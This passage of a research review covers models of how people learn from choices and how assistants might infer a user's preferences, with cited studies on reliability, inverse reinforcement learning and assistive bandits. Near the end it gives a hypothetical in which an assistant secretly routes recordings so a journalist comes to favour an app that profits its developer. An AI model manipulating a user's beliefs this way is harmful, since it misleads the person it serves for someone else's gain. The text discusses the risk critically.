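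Sun and colleagues compared the models on two other data sets using the Akaike information criterion, which doubles the total log-likelihood loss and adds 2 for every parameter, so lower scores are better. For 206 people with 250 trials each, the new model scored 262.5 and the old one 268.8. For 100 people with 400 trials each, the scores were 466.0 and 478.3. After the penalty for extra parameters, the gain in log-likelihood is only about 0.015 per trial. When the same agents worked from people's choices without the internal features, they achieved almost none of the gain on the first data set and about two fifths of it on the second, so the features seem to have helped.

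This gain is much smaller than Centaur's lead over the hybrid model, but the result is a short program, and a designer can see what it would predict if the routes changed. The criterion also measures fit, not prediction of unseen choices. The experiments on stakes and instructions agree well with the idea that the balance between planning and stored values varies.

### An assistant that takes itself as the model

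An assistant built on a language model may mispredict a user's choices if it assumes the user will do what it would do itself, instead of modelling how the user learns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence of this in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave five language models and 120 people the Iowa gambling task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose money over time, and the other two pay less per card but make money overall. All five models chose the good decks more often than people did. In the last ten rounds, people used the two good decks about equally, while each model chose one of them clearly more often than the other.

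Li and colleagues fitted the same learning model to people and language models. The language models chose their highest-valued deck more consistently than people did and had higher values on a parameter that the researchers call a learning rate. In this model, however, a high value means that old outcomes fade slowly, as they would with a low α in the delta rule. An assistant that assumed its user learned like the language models would expect one bad transcript to affect her less than it does.

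Overestimating how consistently a person chooses does even more harm. Suppose the journalist values app A 0.2 above app B and chooses with β = 5, so she opens app A 73 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes β = 20 predicts 98 per cent. Its predictions score 1.09 on average, which is far worse than guessing, because it gives app B only a 2 per cent chance each time she opens it. If it explains her choices by her preferences, it infers a liking for app B worth 0.15 that she doesn't have.

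The five language models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may learn differently, but not necessarily more like people, because better performance in this task went with less human-like behaviour. Oh and Gobet started from models that had not been trained to act as assistants, partly because a 2026 study by Binz and others found that such training makes a model's behaviour less human-like.

Newer models can still make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of products. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the text presented the purchase as a treat than when it presented it as routine. The paper tests a theory that people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. In the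 ten models whose sensitivities to price and quality could be measured, both shifts appeared in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and wording. An assistant built on such a model might correctly predict that a user will treat herself but misjudge how she would respond to a price rise. The experiment involved no learning from outcomes and no new human participants.

A language model may be more useful as a source of information about the world than as a stand-in for the user. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 10,000 problems in which one quantity depends on another, as weight depends on calories eaten. About three quarters of the relationships were straight lines, and most of those sloped upwards. They then trained a small network to solve the problems,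 without using any human answers. The network works roughly like a Bayesian observer whose prior comes from the language model.

They compared the network with people who had drawn the curve they thought lay behind each of 24 scatter plots. Its average squared error in predicting people's curves was 0.017 within the range of the plotted points and 0.022 beyond it, versus 0.026 and 0.042 for a similar network whose starting assumptions came from researchers. These are predictions of people's beliefs rather than their choices. The first network's advantage was larger where people had no data and had to rely on their expectations. Similarly, a user who has just installed an app has seen no transcripts and can judge it only by what she expects of such apps.

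## Learning models outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the researcher decided what the options were, what counted as a reward and when the next choice came. A user decides most of this herself. To be useful to an assistant, the models must also describe choices that no researcher has arranged, and a parameter fitted to one person's choices must still describe her when she next chooses.

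### Posting for likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated likes as the reward. Their model predicts how long a person waits before posting again, rather than which of several options she picks. It comes from research on animals pressing levers. While she waits, she misses the likes that another post would have brought, so waiting costs her more when likes come quickly. Posting again too soon costs her effort. In the standard form of this theory, a wait of length τ costs C/τ in effort and R̄τ in missed rewards, where C is her sensitivity to effort and R̄ is the average reward rate, which she learns from prediction errors. The total cost is lowest at

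τ = √(C / R̄)

If likes come four times as fast, she should wait half as long.

People posted sooner when likes had been plentiful. On Instagram, the wait between posts was about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 per cent. For about 70 per cent of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing better than a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate.

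However, a model that assumes a constant posting rate is easy to beat. A gardener has more to photograph in May, when more people may also be looking at pictures of gardens. Her posts and likes would then rise together, which would count as evidence for the learning model even if the likes had no effect on her posting. Lindström and colleagues adjusted for the weekday, the number of earlier posts and the likes on the last one, but none of these adjustments removes seasonal changes that affect both posts and likes.

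They also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they liked for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, in random order. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes (p = 0.013). So likes can change how often people post, at least over a few minutes.

### Taste that looks like learning

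In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues analyzed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of a food delivery service. They found three patterns that learning models predict. Customers explored partly to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants, adjusted how much they explored according to the average quality of restaurants in their city, and used what restaurants had in common to judge which new ones were promising. A plain delta rule cannot produce the first or third pattern, because it stores no uncertainty and learns about each restaurant separately. The data contain only about eight orders per customer on average, so they reveal much more about customers in general than about any one customer.

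Order records also lack the points that participants earn in a laboratory task, so researchers have to infer the reward. A customer who orders again may have loved the meal, or she may not have looked any further. She may also have come to like the food because she orders it so often. Customers choose their restaurants instead of being assigned them at random, and this alone can make fixed tastes look like learning.

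Suppose half of all customers prefer restaurant A and order from it nine times in ten, while the other half prefer restaurant B and order from it just as often. Everyone enjoys 80 per cent of the meals from their preferred restaurant and 20 per cent of those from the other. Past meals have no effect on where anyone orders. An analyst will still find that customers return to the same restaurant after 88 per cent of good meals but only 65 per cent of bad ones, because a good meal is more likely to have come from the customer's preferred restaurant, where she usually orders anyway. The analyst can avoid mistaking this difference for learning by comparing a customer's good and bad meals from the same restaurant, since she returns equally often after both. But a customer's eight orders will usually include very few bad meals from any one restaurant.

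Sfeir, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared taste and learning directly in *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework*, fitting several models to 1,660 route choices by 83 people. "Bayesian" in the title refers to how they estimated the parameters, and the learners in their models follow a delta rule. One route always took 5 minutes. The other had a 60 per cent chance of taking 2 minutes and otherwise took 7, which participants had to discover by trying it. Each person made ten choices in a driving simulator, where they sat through the journey, and ten in an online survey that only told them how long the journey took.

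| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood loss per choice | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed preference for everyone | 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| One delta-rule learner for everyone | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Three groups with fixed preferences | 18 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Three groups of delta-rule learners | 30 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

A model with three groups, each with different fixed tastes, explained the choices better than a model with a single kind of learner. Adding learning to the three-group model improved the fit a little more, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Not all of this gain is due to learning, because the model with learning also allows preferences to differ between the simulator and the survey.

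The researchers tested each model on the same choices they had used to fit it. They also left out 20 people who had always taken the same route. A fixed preference describes these people perfectly, so leaving them out favours the learning models. An assistant that assumed everyone had the same tastes would mistake users with a fixed preference for people who had learned from good results.

### Testing the same person twice

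*Test-retest reliability* measures how well differences between people's fitted values persist when the same people are measured again, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in fitted values that comes from lasting differences between people, rather than from noise and day-to-day change. Suppose an assistant fits learning rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to three users in January. If the February values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the two sets correlate perfectly, although the January values are now too low for everyone. If the February values are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the January values do not predict who learns fast.

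Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, tested 150 people twice, about twelve days apart. In each session, participants made 150 choices between two symbols. The better symbol won a point three times in four, and the symbols swapped roles nine times. The reliability of the model's parameters was good to excellent (at least 0.6) when the researchers used the spread of parameters across the whole group to help estimate each person's, but poor (below 0.4) when they fitted the model to each person's choices alone. They had already excluded 58 people who performed no better than chance in at least one session, and an assistant can't exclude users on that basis.

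Practice can also change the parameters. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues, 2025), 103 people learned which robots to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. Those who returned repeated the task 3, 14 and 28 days later. People were right 85 per cent of the time in the first session and nearly always from the second on. Their fitted sensitivity to rewards and penalties almost tripled between the first two sessions, and their learning rates for rewards correlated at only 0.40 between sessions.

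The researchers suspect people had noticed that every robot needing repair had a matching one that didn't, so they could work out some answers by elimination. When 110 other people did a new version without this shortcut, performance improved much less with practice, and the correlation for the same learning rate rose to 0.85. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest giving people a session to get used to the task before measuring anything that should be stable. An assistant should likewise be slow to treat what it learns in a user's first days with a new app as a lasting trait.

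Simulations give a rough upper limit on the reliability of the model-based weight. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, simulated learners with known weights on a 201-trial version of the two-step task and found a correlation of 0.82 between true and fitted weights. If a person's true weight never changed, two estimates of it would correlate at about 0.82², or 0.67. The correlation of 0.68 that Kool and colleagues found for a 125-trial session implies a limit of about 0.46. People's weights also change with stakes, instructions and experience, which lowers reliability further.

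### A person's own record or the group average

Pike, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*, tested whether a person's own parameters predict their choices in another session better than the group's average parameters do. Fifty-eight people did two tasks twice, at least two weeks apart. One task resembled the one with the robots, and the other asked which of two familiar circles was closer in size to a new circle. People's own parameters predicted their choices in the other session better than chance, but they beat the group's average in only one of four comparisons. That comparison used the second session to predict the first, whereas an assistant has to predict future choices. With 58 people, the study could have missed a modest advantage for individual parameters.

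Simple arithmetic helps explain the result. Suppose a parameter has reliability r and its fitted values have a variance of 1 in both sessions. An assistant that predicts a user's later value will equal her earlier one has an average squared error of 2(1 − r), compared with 1 if it predicts the group average for everyone. Her earlier value is therefore the better guess only if the reliability is above 0.5. The last column of the table is for a weighted mixture of the two predictions.

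| Reliability | Error using her own earlier value | Error using the group average | Error using the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many choices an assistant needs. If the unreliability is noise that averages out over more choices, and a record of n choices has reliability r, then a person's own estimate draws level with the group average after

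n(1 − r) / r

choices. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, parameters fitted to one person's 150 choices alone had a reliability below 0.4, so the assistant would need more than 225 choices. At one interview a week, that would take the journalist over four years. Someone who makes ten such choices a day would get there in a little over three weeks. For the model-based weight, the two simulations suggest about 100 to 150 trials, but these are trials of a task designed to reveal the weight, and everyday choices are usually less informative.

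A simple tally may need less data than a learning model. In the same experiment, people repeated a choice after losing a point 44 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between people. This measure had a reliability of at least 0.6 with about 60 losses per person per session, so after 40 losses or fewer, a person's own tally would predict her choices better than the group average would. But failures may be rare in everyday use. If one transcript in five is useless, the journalist might need up to 200 interviews to collect 40 failures.

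These estimates assume that the user stays the same while the assistant collects her choices. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were less sensitive to negative feedback when they were happy and more sensitive when they were stressed. Choices from many days average out such moods, but the assistant can't use them to tell which mood the user is in today. If she has changed permanently, her old choices will mislead the assistant.

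### Partial pooling

An assistant doesn't have to choose between the user's own record and the average. *Partial pooling* draws each person's estimate towards the group's, and does so more strongly when her own data are weak. In the simplest case,

estimate = r × (her own value) + (1 − r) × (group average)

Suppose the journalist's choices give a learning rate of 0.9 and the average user has 0.5. The assistant should use 0.66 if the reliability is 0.4, and 0.84 if it is 0.85. For a new user with no record, the assistant uses the average, then gives her own choices more weight as they accumulate. The expected error of this mixture, shown in the last column of the table, is never larger than that of either alternative. The mixture works like the Bayesian observer's starting distribution, except that the assistant uses other people's data to set its starting belief about the user.

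Partial pooling can raise reliability because it pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average more than clear ones. If a person's choices fit a learning rate of 0.3 almost as well as one of 0.9, her estimate moves a long way towards the average, while a clear estimate hardly moves. Pulling everyone's estimate by the same proportion would not change the correlation between sessions. The uneven pull probably explains much of the difference between the two fitting methods that Williams and colleagues tried.

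Zorowitz and colleagues obtained their reliability of 0.85 by fitting data from different sessions together, which lets the model separate lasting differences from noise. Pike and colleagues did the same and found higher correlations for most parameters, but they note that the advantage is lost if one uses only a separate estimate from each session. An assistant has only the earlier choices when it makes a prediction, so its predictions will probably be less accurate than a reliability of 0.85 suggests.

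The assistant must also decide which group to use. An average over people who keep switching and people who stick to one app may describe neither. After 20 choices each, most people in the study by Sfeir and colleagues could be assigned to one of the three groups with near certainty, so an assistant could move its estimate for a user towards the group she resembles. That certainty is somewhat overstated, because the same choices were used to define the groups. Lindström and colleagues found four groups among their social media users. People in one group responded so little to likes that the constant-rate model explained their posting better than the learning model did.

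### From a laboratory task to daily life

A stable parameter would be more useful if it also predicted what a person does outside the task used to measure it. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this with 67 people who had alcohol use disorder. Participants did the two-step task once, then reported their drinking by smartphone for up to a year. Every eight days, they also said whether they planned to drink less than usual, planned to drink no more than usual, or had no particular plan.

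The model-based weight did not predict how often people planned to cut down, or how much they drank when they had no plan. But when people planned to drink less, those with higher weights cut down more (an interaction of −1.06 on a logarithmic scale, p = 0.001). A weight one standard deviation (0.22) higher went with a further reduction of about a fifth. On days when people planned to drink less, the model predicted 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest weight and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest (a small bottle of beer contains about 13 grams). The 5.9-gram gap has a standard error of 3.4, so its size is very uncertain. The effect seems to come mainly from days without any alcohol, rather than from smaller amounts on drinking days. It remained after the researchers controlled for reasoning, working memory and another cognitive test, but the study was observational,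 so something else might explain both the weight and the drinking.

*Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, a larger study, found no such link. In it, 236 people did a 500-trial two-step task and reported on a smartphone, eight times a day for a week, whether they had felt a desire in the past hour, whether it conflicted with another goal, and whether they had acted on it. Across 13,190 reports, the model-based weight did not predict whether people acted on their desires, either alone or in combination with impulsivity or compulsivity. One measure of brain activity during the task did predict this in combination with these traits (p = 0.033 and 0.037), but adding the combinations of brain measures and traits made the overall model slightly worse on a criterion that penalises complexity.

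The situation did predict people's behaviour. They were more likely to act on strong desires and less likely to act on desires that conflicted strongly with a goal. Part of this result comes from the analysis counting reports without a desire as having zero strength and no action. But when the researchers looked only at desires that conflicted with a goal, the brain measures and personality traits still did not improve predictions based on the strength of the desire and of the conflict.

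The two studies tested different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. A tendency to plan may help people carry out an intention they stated for the week but not help them resist an afternoon snack. The positive result could also be due to chance, since the study had 67 participants, all with the same disorder, and no comparison group.

Even if the finding holds up, only about 16 per cent of the variation in daily drinking came from lasting differences between people. The rest came from day-to-day changes within the same person, which an assistant can't predict from a fixed trait alone. The assistant would probably learn more by asking the user what she intends to do this week. That takes one question instead of 200 trials, and in the drinking study the model-based weight was informative only when combined with the answer to such a question.

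## Assistants that infer preferences from a learning user

Asking the journalist what she intends to do helps only if she knows. Someone who has just installed two apps may not yet know which she prefers, and her early choices are partly attempts to find out. An assistant that treats those choices as evidence of settled preferences will misjudge what she prefers, even if it predicts her next choice well.

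*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour. It looks for rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns given rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for studying the inverse problem in 2000. They thought it might help to model how people and animals learn, and that it could give a machine a goal to pursue. They knew a machine could copy the behaviour instead, but thought rewards often describe it more compactly. Rewards also carry over to new situations, so an assistant that knows the journalist cares only about reliability can choose for her between two apps she has never used.

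### A user who already knows what she wants

An assistant can't infer a user's preferences from her choices without assuming something about how she chooses, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Without such an assumption, any preferences could explain any record of choices. A journalist who always opens app A may like it best and choose well, or like it least and choose as badly as possible. More data won't help, because both explanations predict the same choices. The usual assumption is that she knows what each option is worth to her and follows the softmax rule, so that she errs only at random.

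This assumption turns exploration into taste. Suppose the journalist knows that her old app succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a new app comes out. She uses the new one for six interviews to see how good it is, gets two usable transcripts, and goes back to the old one for the next two interviews. The assistant sees only which app she opened. She chose the new app six times out of eight, so with β = 5 the softmax rule implies that she values it more by

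ln(6/2) / 5 = 0.22

In fact she has just rejected the new app. As a Beta observer who started from Beta(1, 1), she now expects 0.38 from it, so she prefers the old one by about the same amount. The order of her choices shows this, since she tried the new app and then left it. But the usual method treats her choices as draws from fixed probabilities, so it would give the same result whatever order they came in.

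### Helping someone who is still finding out

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simple model of this situation, the *assistive bandit*. In each round, the journalist asks for an app, the assistant opens either that app or another one, and she sees the transcript. The assistant knows which app she asked for and which one it opened, but never sees whether the transcript was usable. Its goal is to get her as many usable transcripts as possible.

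This would be easy if she already knew the apps. The assistant could count her requests and always open the app she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that her expected total loss, compared with using the better app from the start, would then never exceed

d / (√f_A − √f_B)²

where d is the difference in reliability, and f_A and f_B are the shares of her requests that go to the better and the worse app. With d = 0.2 and shares of 0.73 and 0.27, the limit is 1.8 usable transcripts, however many years she uses the assistant.

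If she is still learning, the same rule can make her mistake permanent. Suppose again that her old app succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but the new one succeeds 80 per cent, which she doesn't know. She always asks for the app she expects to do better. Her belief about the new app starts at Beta(2, 1), so she expects 0.67 and asks for it first. There is a one-in-five chance that this first transcript is useless. If it is, her expectation drops to 0.50, and she asks for the old app from then on. The assistant soon counts more requests for the old app and opens it every time. She never sees another transcript from the new app that might change her mind, so she keeps losing an average of 0.2 usable transcripts a week.

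This learner would have got stuck without an assistant too, but the rule can also harm someone who would have corrected her own mistake. If she occasionally asks for the new app out of curiosity, the assistant treats the request as a slip and opens her usual app, so she learns nothing about the new one.

A better assistant deliberately opens every app from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise opens the one the user has asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that if she asks most often for whichever app has the best average so far, the proportion of this assistant's choices that are mistakes approaches zero.

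A poor learner can be very easy to help. Someone who follows *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats her choice after a success and switches after a failure. If app A produces a usable transcript 80 per cent of the time and app B 20 per cent, she uses app A for 80 per cent of her interviews and never improves, so 68 per cent of her transcripts are usable. But an assistant that opens the apps for her can infer every outcome from her next request. After it opens app A, for example, she asks for A again if the transcript was usable and for B if it was not. The assistant therefore has as much information as if it had read the transcripts, and can find the better app as quickly as the best possible learner. It then opens app A every time, even when she asks for B, which raises the share of usable transcripts to 80 per cent.

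A Beta observer with a long record is harder to help, because she asks for app A again whether or not the last transcript was usable. Chan and colleagues show that to pick the best of N options with an error rate of at most e, any assistant needs requests that carry at least (1 − e) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. For four apps and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 0.8 bits. In their simulations, users whose first five requests carried more information lost less once they had help (a correlation of −0.82).

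### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

Chan and colleagues also trained assistants for particular kinds of simulated user and then paired each assistant with the other kinds. Each user chose 50 times among four options with unknown success rates. A "best so far" user picks the option with the best record but chooses at random one time in ten. A "probability matching" user picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best. A "curious" user adds a bonus for uncertainty and chooses by a softmax rule. A "near-optimal" user strikes an almost perfect balance between trying out options and using the ones that seem best. The table shows how many extra successes each user got with an assistant.

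| Actual user | Assistant assumes the right kind | Assumes best so far | Assumes win-stay, lose-shift | Assumes near-optimal | Assumes she knows the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 2.13 | 2.13 | −0.60 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | 3.75 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Probability matching | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Curious | 2.43 | 1.76 | −1.19 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
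| Near-optimal | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The assistant built on the usual assumption (last column) left every user except the curious one worse off than having no assistant. Assuming some kind of learning was not always safer. The assistant trained for near-optimal users harmed two of the four imperfect learners badly and a third slightly. The one trained for "best so far" users helped all four, so it is a sensible default when a designer doesn't know how users learn. Near-optimal users had little to gain from an assistant, and the researchers attribute these users' small loss under the right model to imperfect training.

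In another test, the assistant only watched five choices and estimated the success rates of the options. When it assumed that the user already knew them, its estimates for three of the five kinds of learner were worse than if it had watched nothing.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) made a similar comparison in a task with several steps. Simulated users moved around a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward could have one of five sizes, and an observer inferring these sizes began by giving each of the 25 combinations a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts by a user who was learning, an observer that assumed the user's behaviour was fixed gave the true combination barely more than 4 per cent. The result was about as bad when the user's behaviour was fixed and the observer assumed the user was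 learning.

Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less damage. Giles and Chan varied λ, the parameter that in the two-step task sets how directly the final outcome updates the value of an earlier choice. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 per cent. Only the most extreme mismatches were as harmful as ignoring learning altogether. However, the observer was always given the correct β and the user's starting expectations, which a real assistant would have to estimate.

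Treating a learning user as fixed did the most damage early on, and less as she settled into good habits. Giles and Chan think this supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. An assistant that can't model learning could similarly give little weight to a user's behavior in the first weeks with a new app.

A learner can even reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Suppose a machine has two buttons and gives an apple or a banana at random, whichever button is pressed. An expert, who knows this, has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. A learner who doesn't know it tends to press the same button again after getting the fruit she likes, and to switch after getting the other.

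### How accurate the user model must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the user model can cause a huge error in the inferred preferences, although Giles and Chan's results suggest that a roughly correct model is good enough. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average log-likelihood advantage of the true model over the assumed one. For any positive error, however small, they can construct a user who stays that close to the assumed model in every situation, and a record of her most likely choices. From that record, the assistant infers preferences that are wrong by more than 70 per cent of the largest possible error.

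The proof requires choices on a continuous scale, such as the position of a volume slider. Suppose the journalist stops the slider within a particular millionth of the scale. The assistant assumes the probability of this is 0.000001, but it is really 0.001. The model error is only 0.006 because the true probability is still small, but the assistant underestimates the likelihood of her choice by a factor of 1,000. If she is this likely to stop there only when she has certain preferences, the assistant misses the strongest evidence for them.

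A real user is unlikely to have such peaks at exactly the points that happen to be in her record. Hong and colleagues exclude them by assuming *strong log-concavity*: as the strength of a preference changes, the logarithm of each choice's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. If a growing liking for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, for example, liking chocolate even more can't make her likelier to choose vanilla again. They also assume that a single set of preferences fits the record best. Under these assumptions,

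expected squared error about preferences ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error is now an average over the situations the user actually meets, so rare situations matter little. Halving it halves the limit.

For a choice between two apps, the softmax rule gives c = β²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing app A. In the example of the five transcripts, the journalist was a Beta observer who stayed with app A with probability 0.74, while the assistant assumed a delta rule and predicted 0.64. The model error is about 0.025 and c is about 5, so the limit on the squared error is 0.01. The assistant could therefore misjudge her liking for app A by about 0.10, and it did misjudge it by that amount. It is harder to tell how much someone cares about a choice she nearly always makes. If the journalist chose app A 98 per cent of the time, c would be only about 0.5, and the same model error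 could lead the assistant to misjudge her liking by about 0.3.

Hong and colleagues found no sign of the extreme case in their experiments. In one, ten people played *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from an ideal player towards one fitted to these people, the error in the inferred landing site fell steadily. Simulated players who had practised too little gave similar results, but their skill stayed fixed while they played, so this is little evidence about users who learn while their choices are being recorded. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks, such as a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe. They warn that a designer who wrongly relies on the limit may not notice how bad the inferred preferences are.

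### Users with a wrong picture of the system

Random error poorly describes the actions of a user who misunderstands how a system works, as some participants in the two-step task probably did. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) instead look for beliefs about the system that would make her actions nearly optimal. They first observe her in several tasks whose goals they know. One task isn't enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain anything she did in it. The assistant then infers the result she expects from her next action and carries out whichever action actually produces it.

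Twelve people tested this method in Lunar Lander, playing 45 rounds alone and 45 with the assistant. Alone, they often crashed, and they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They landed successfully much more often with the assistant. They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions (5.25 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.75) and that they intuitively understood its physics (6.00, up from 4.58). But the assistant had made the game behave more as they already expected, without correcting those expectations, so they would probably have started crashing again without it.

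Reddy and colleagues assume that a user's mental model stays the same. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict how that mental model changes with each new observation. The network learns from people's actions alone, by finding the changes that best explain what they did. The data came from twelve people learning to steer a robot arm with finger gestures.

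Ten other people then traced a diamond with the arm, which pulled to one side, so they had to learn to compensate. In one condition they did this alone, and in the other the robot mixed its own commands equally with theirs to teach them. The robot exaggerated the sideways pull at first so they would notice it sooner. People's own commands were closer to ideal when the robot taught them (p = 0.001), but they did not feel they had performed better or understood the arm better (p = 0.69 and 0.30). All ten had a technical background, and each run lasted only about a minute.

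Together, the two studies suggest that an assistant can't rely on users to report how well they understand a system.

Tian and colleagues made few assumptions about how people learn, which makes inference less accurate than starting from the right assumptions. Shah and colleagues measured this loss in a related problem, in which a network had to learn how simulated users plan, including any biases, before inferring their goals. Averaged over 12 kinds of user, a machine that pursued the inferred goals earned 86 to 90 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 80 per cent when the network assumed that users made random errors. But when users planned perfectly, the network reached only about 87 per cent, while an exact calculation based on the right assumption reached 98 per cent.

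### What newer work has added

An observer that only needs to identify the best option may not need a detailed model of how the user learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider users such as a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, eventually shrinks to zero. The observer can then guess that her latest choice is the best one. If the journalist misses eight usable transcripts before she settles on an app, someone who followed these guesses would miss at most nine.

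Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover how much better the best option is. The journalist might settle on app A in the same way whether app B is slightly worse or useless, so the observer couldn't tell how much she would pay to keep app A. She reveals more if she keeps making mistakes. Suppose her estimates approach the true values and she keeps choosing by the softmax rule with β = 5. If she ends up choosing app A 73 per cent of the time, the observer can infer a gap of 0.2. The observer has to know β to do this, and the result is only as good as the assumption that she still errs at random.

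Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoid inferring preferences. Their assistant already knows what counts as success, and estimates only how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what she does when she ignores it. They show why this matters with a small example. A safe first step earns 0.5. A bolder step leads to a second choice, where the right option earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. On her own, the user takes the safe step, and would choose at random if she ever reached the second choice. Suppose the assistant always suggests the ideal plan and she accepts each suggestion with probability α. Her expected earnings are

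(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α

With α = 0.25, this is 0.44, less than the 0.5 she earns alone. The advice helps only if she accepts more than half of it, because otherwise it too often leads her into a situation she can't handle.

In simulations with users who accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, an assistant that estimated their behaviour by Bayes' rule did much better than one that always suggested the ideal action. Greatly overestimating how often users accept suggestions did the most harm. However, the method assumes that the user's own way of choosing doesn't change, so for a learner, its estimates would mix what she does now with what she did as a beginner.

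Other recent work also relaxes the usual assumption only in part. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the user still knows her objective from the start. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tracks rewards that change over time. It updates its estimates with a constant step size, which helps for the same reason that a constant learning rate suits a changing environment. However, it assumes that the learners it observes improve by following the slope of the reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) accounts for how the observer's behaviour affects the other person's, but that person is an expert.

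### Teaching and steering

An assistant that can predict how experience changes a user's mind can choose her experiences to change it. Tian and colleagues found in simulations that an assistant may do this even if nobody makes it a goal. In one simulation, a person uses a robot arm to put an object into one of three trays, without noticing that only one has enough room. The researchers rewarded the robot for getting the object into the correct tray with as little intervention as possible. Because the robot could predict how her goal would change, it intervened strongly at first, until she wanted the correct tray, and then needed to help less. A robot that didn't model her learning failed to change her mind and eventually let her use the tray she wanted.

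In that simulation, the robot was right about the trays because the researchers had assumed that it knew best. An assistant could use the same ability to mislead its user. Suppose both transcription apps succeed with 80 per cent of clear recordings and 40 per cent of noisy ones, and the assistant's developer earns money whenever it opens app A. The assistant sends ten clear recordings to app A and ten noisy ones to app B, which typically gives eight usable transcripts from A and four from B. If the journalist is a Beta observer who overlooks the difference in the recordings, she now estimates a success rate of 0.75 for app A and 0.42 for app B. With β = 5, she asks for app A with probability 0.84. The transcripts are all real, and the assistant has told her nothing false. If it then infers her preferences from her requests, it will infer a preference for app A that it created itself. Giles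 and Chan raise a related worry, that better models of what individuals want could make online scams more effective.

One reply is that an assistant affects what a user learns whether or not it models her learning. Tian and colleagues point out that a robot's actions inevitably become part of a person's experience. The assistant that always opens the most requested app has no model of learning, but it can still keep the journalist from discovering a better app. Leaving learning out of the user model therefore makes the assistant's influence harder to foresee but does not remove it.

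A designer can also reward the assistant for making the user's beliefs more accurate. When the robot's task was to teach, Tian and colleagues rewarded it for bringing a person's beliefs about the arm's movement closer to how it actually moved, and penalized it for intervening. In three of four simulated cases, the robot stopped intervening once the person's beliefs were accurate. In the fourth, the person ignored small discrepancies, so the robot kept intervening.

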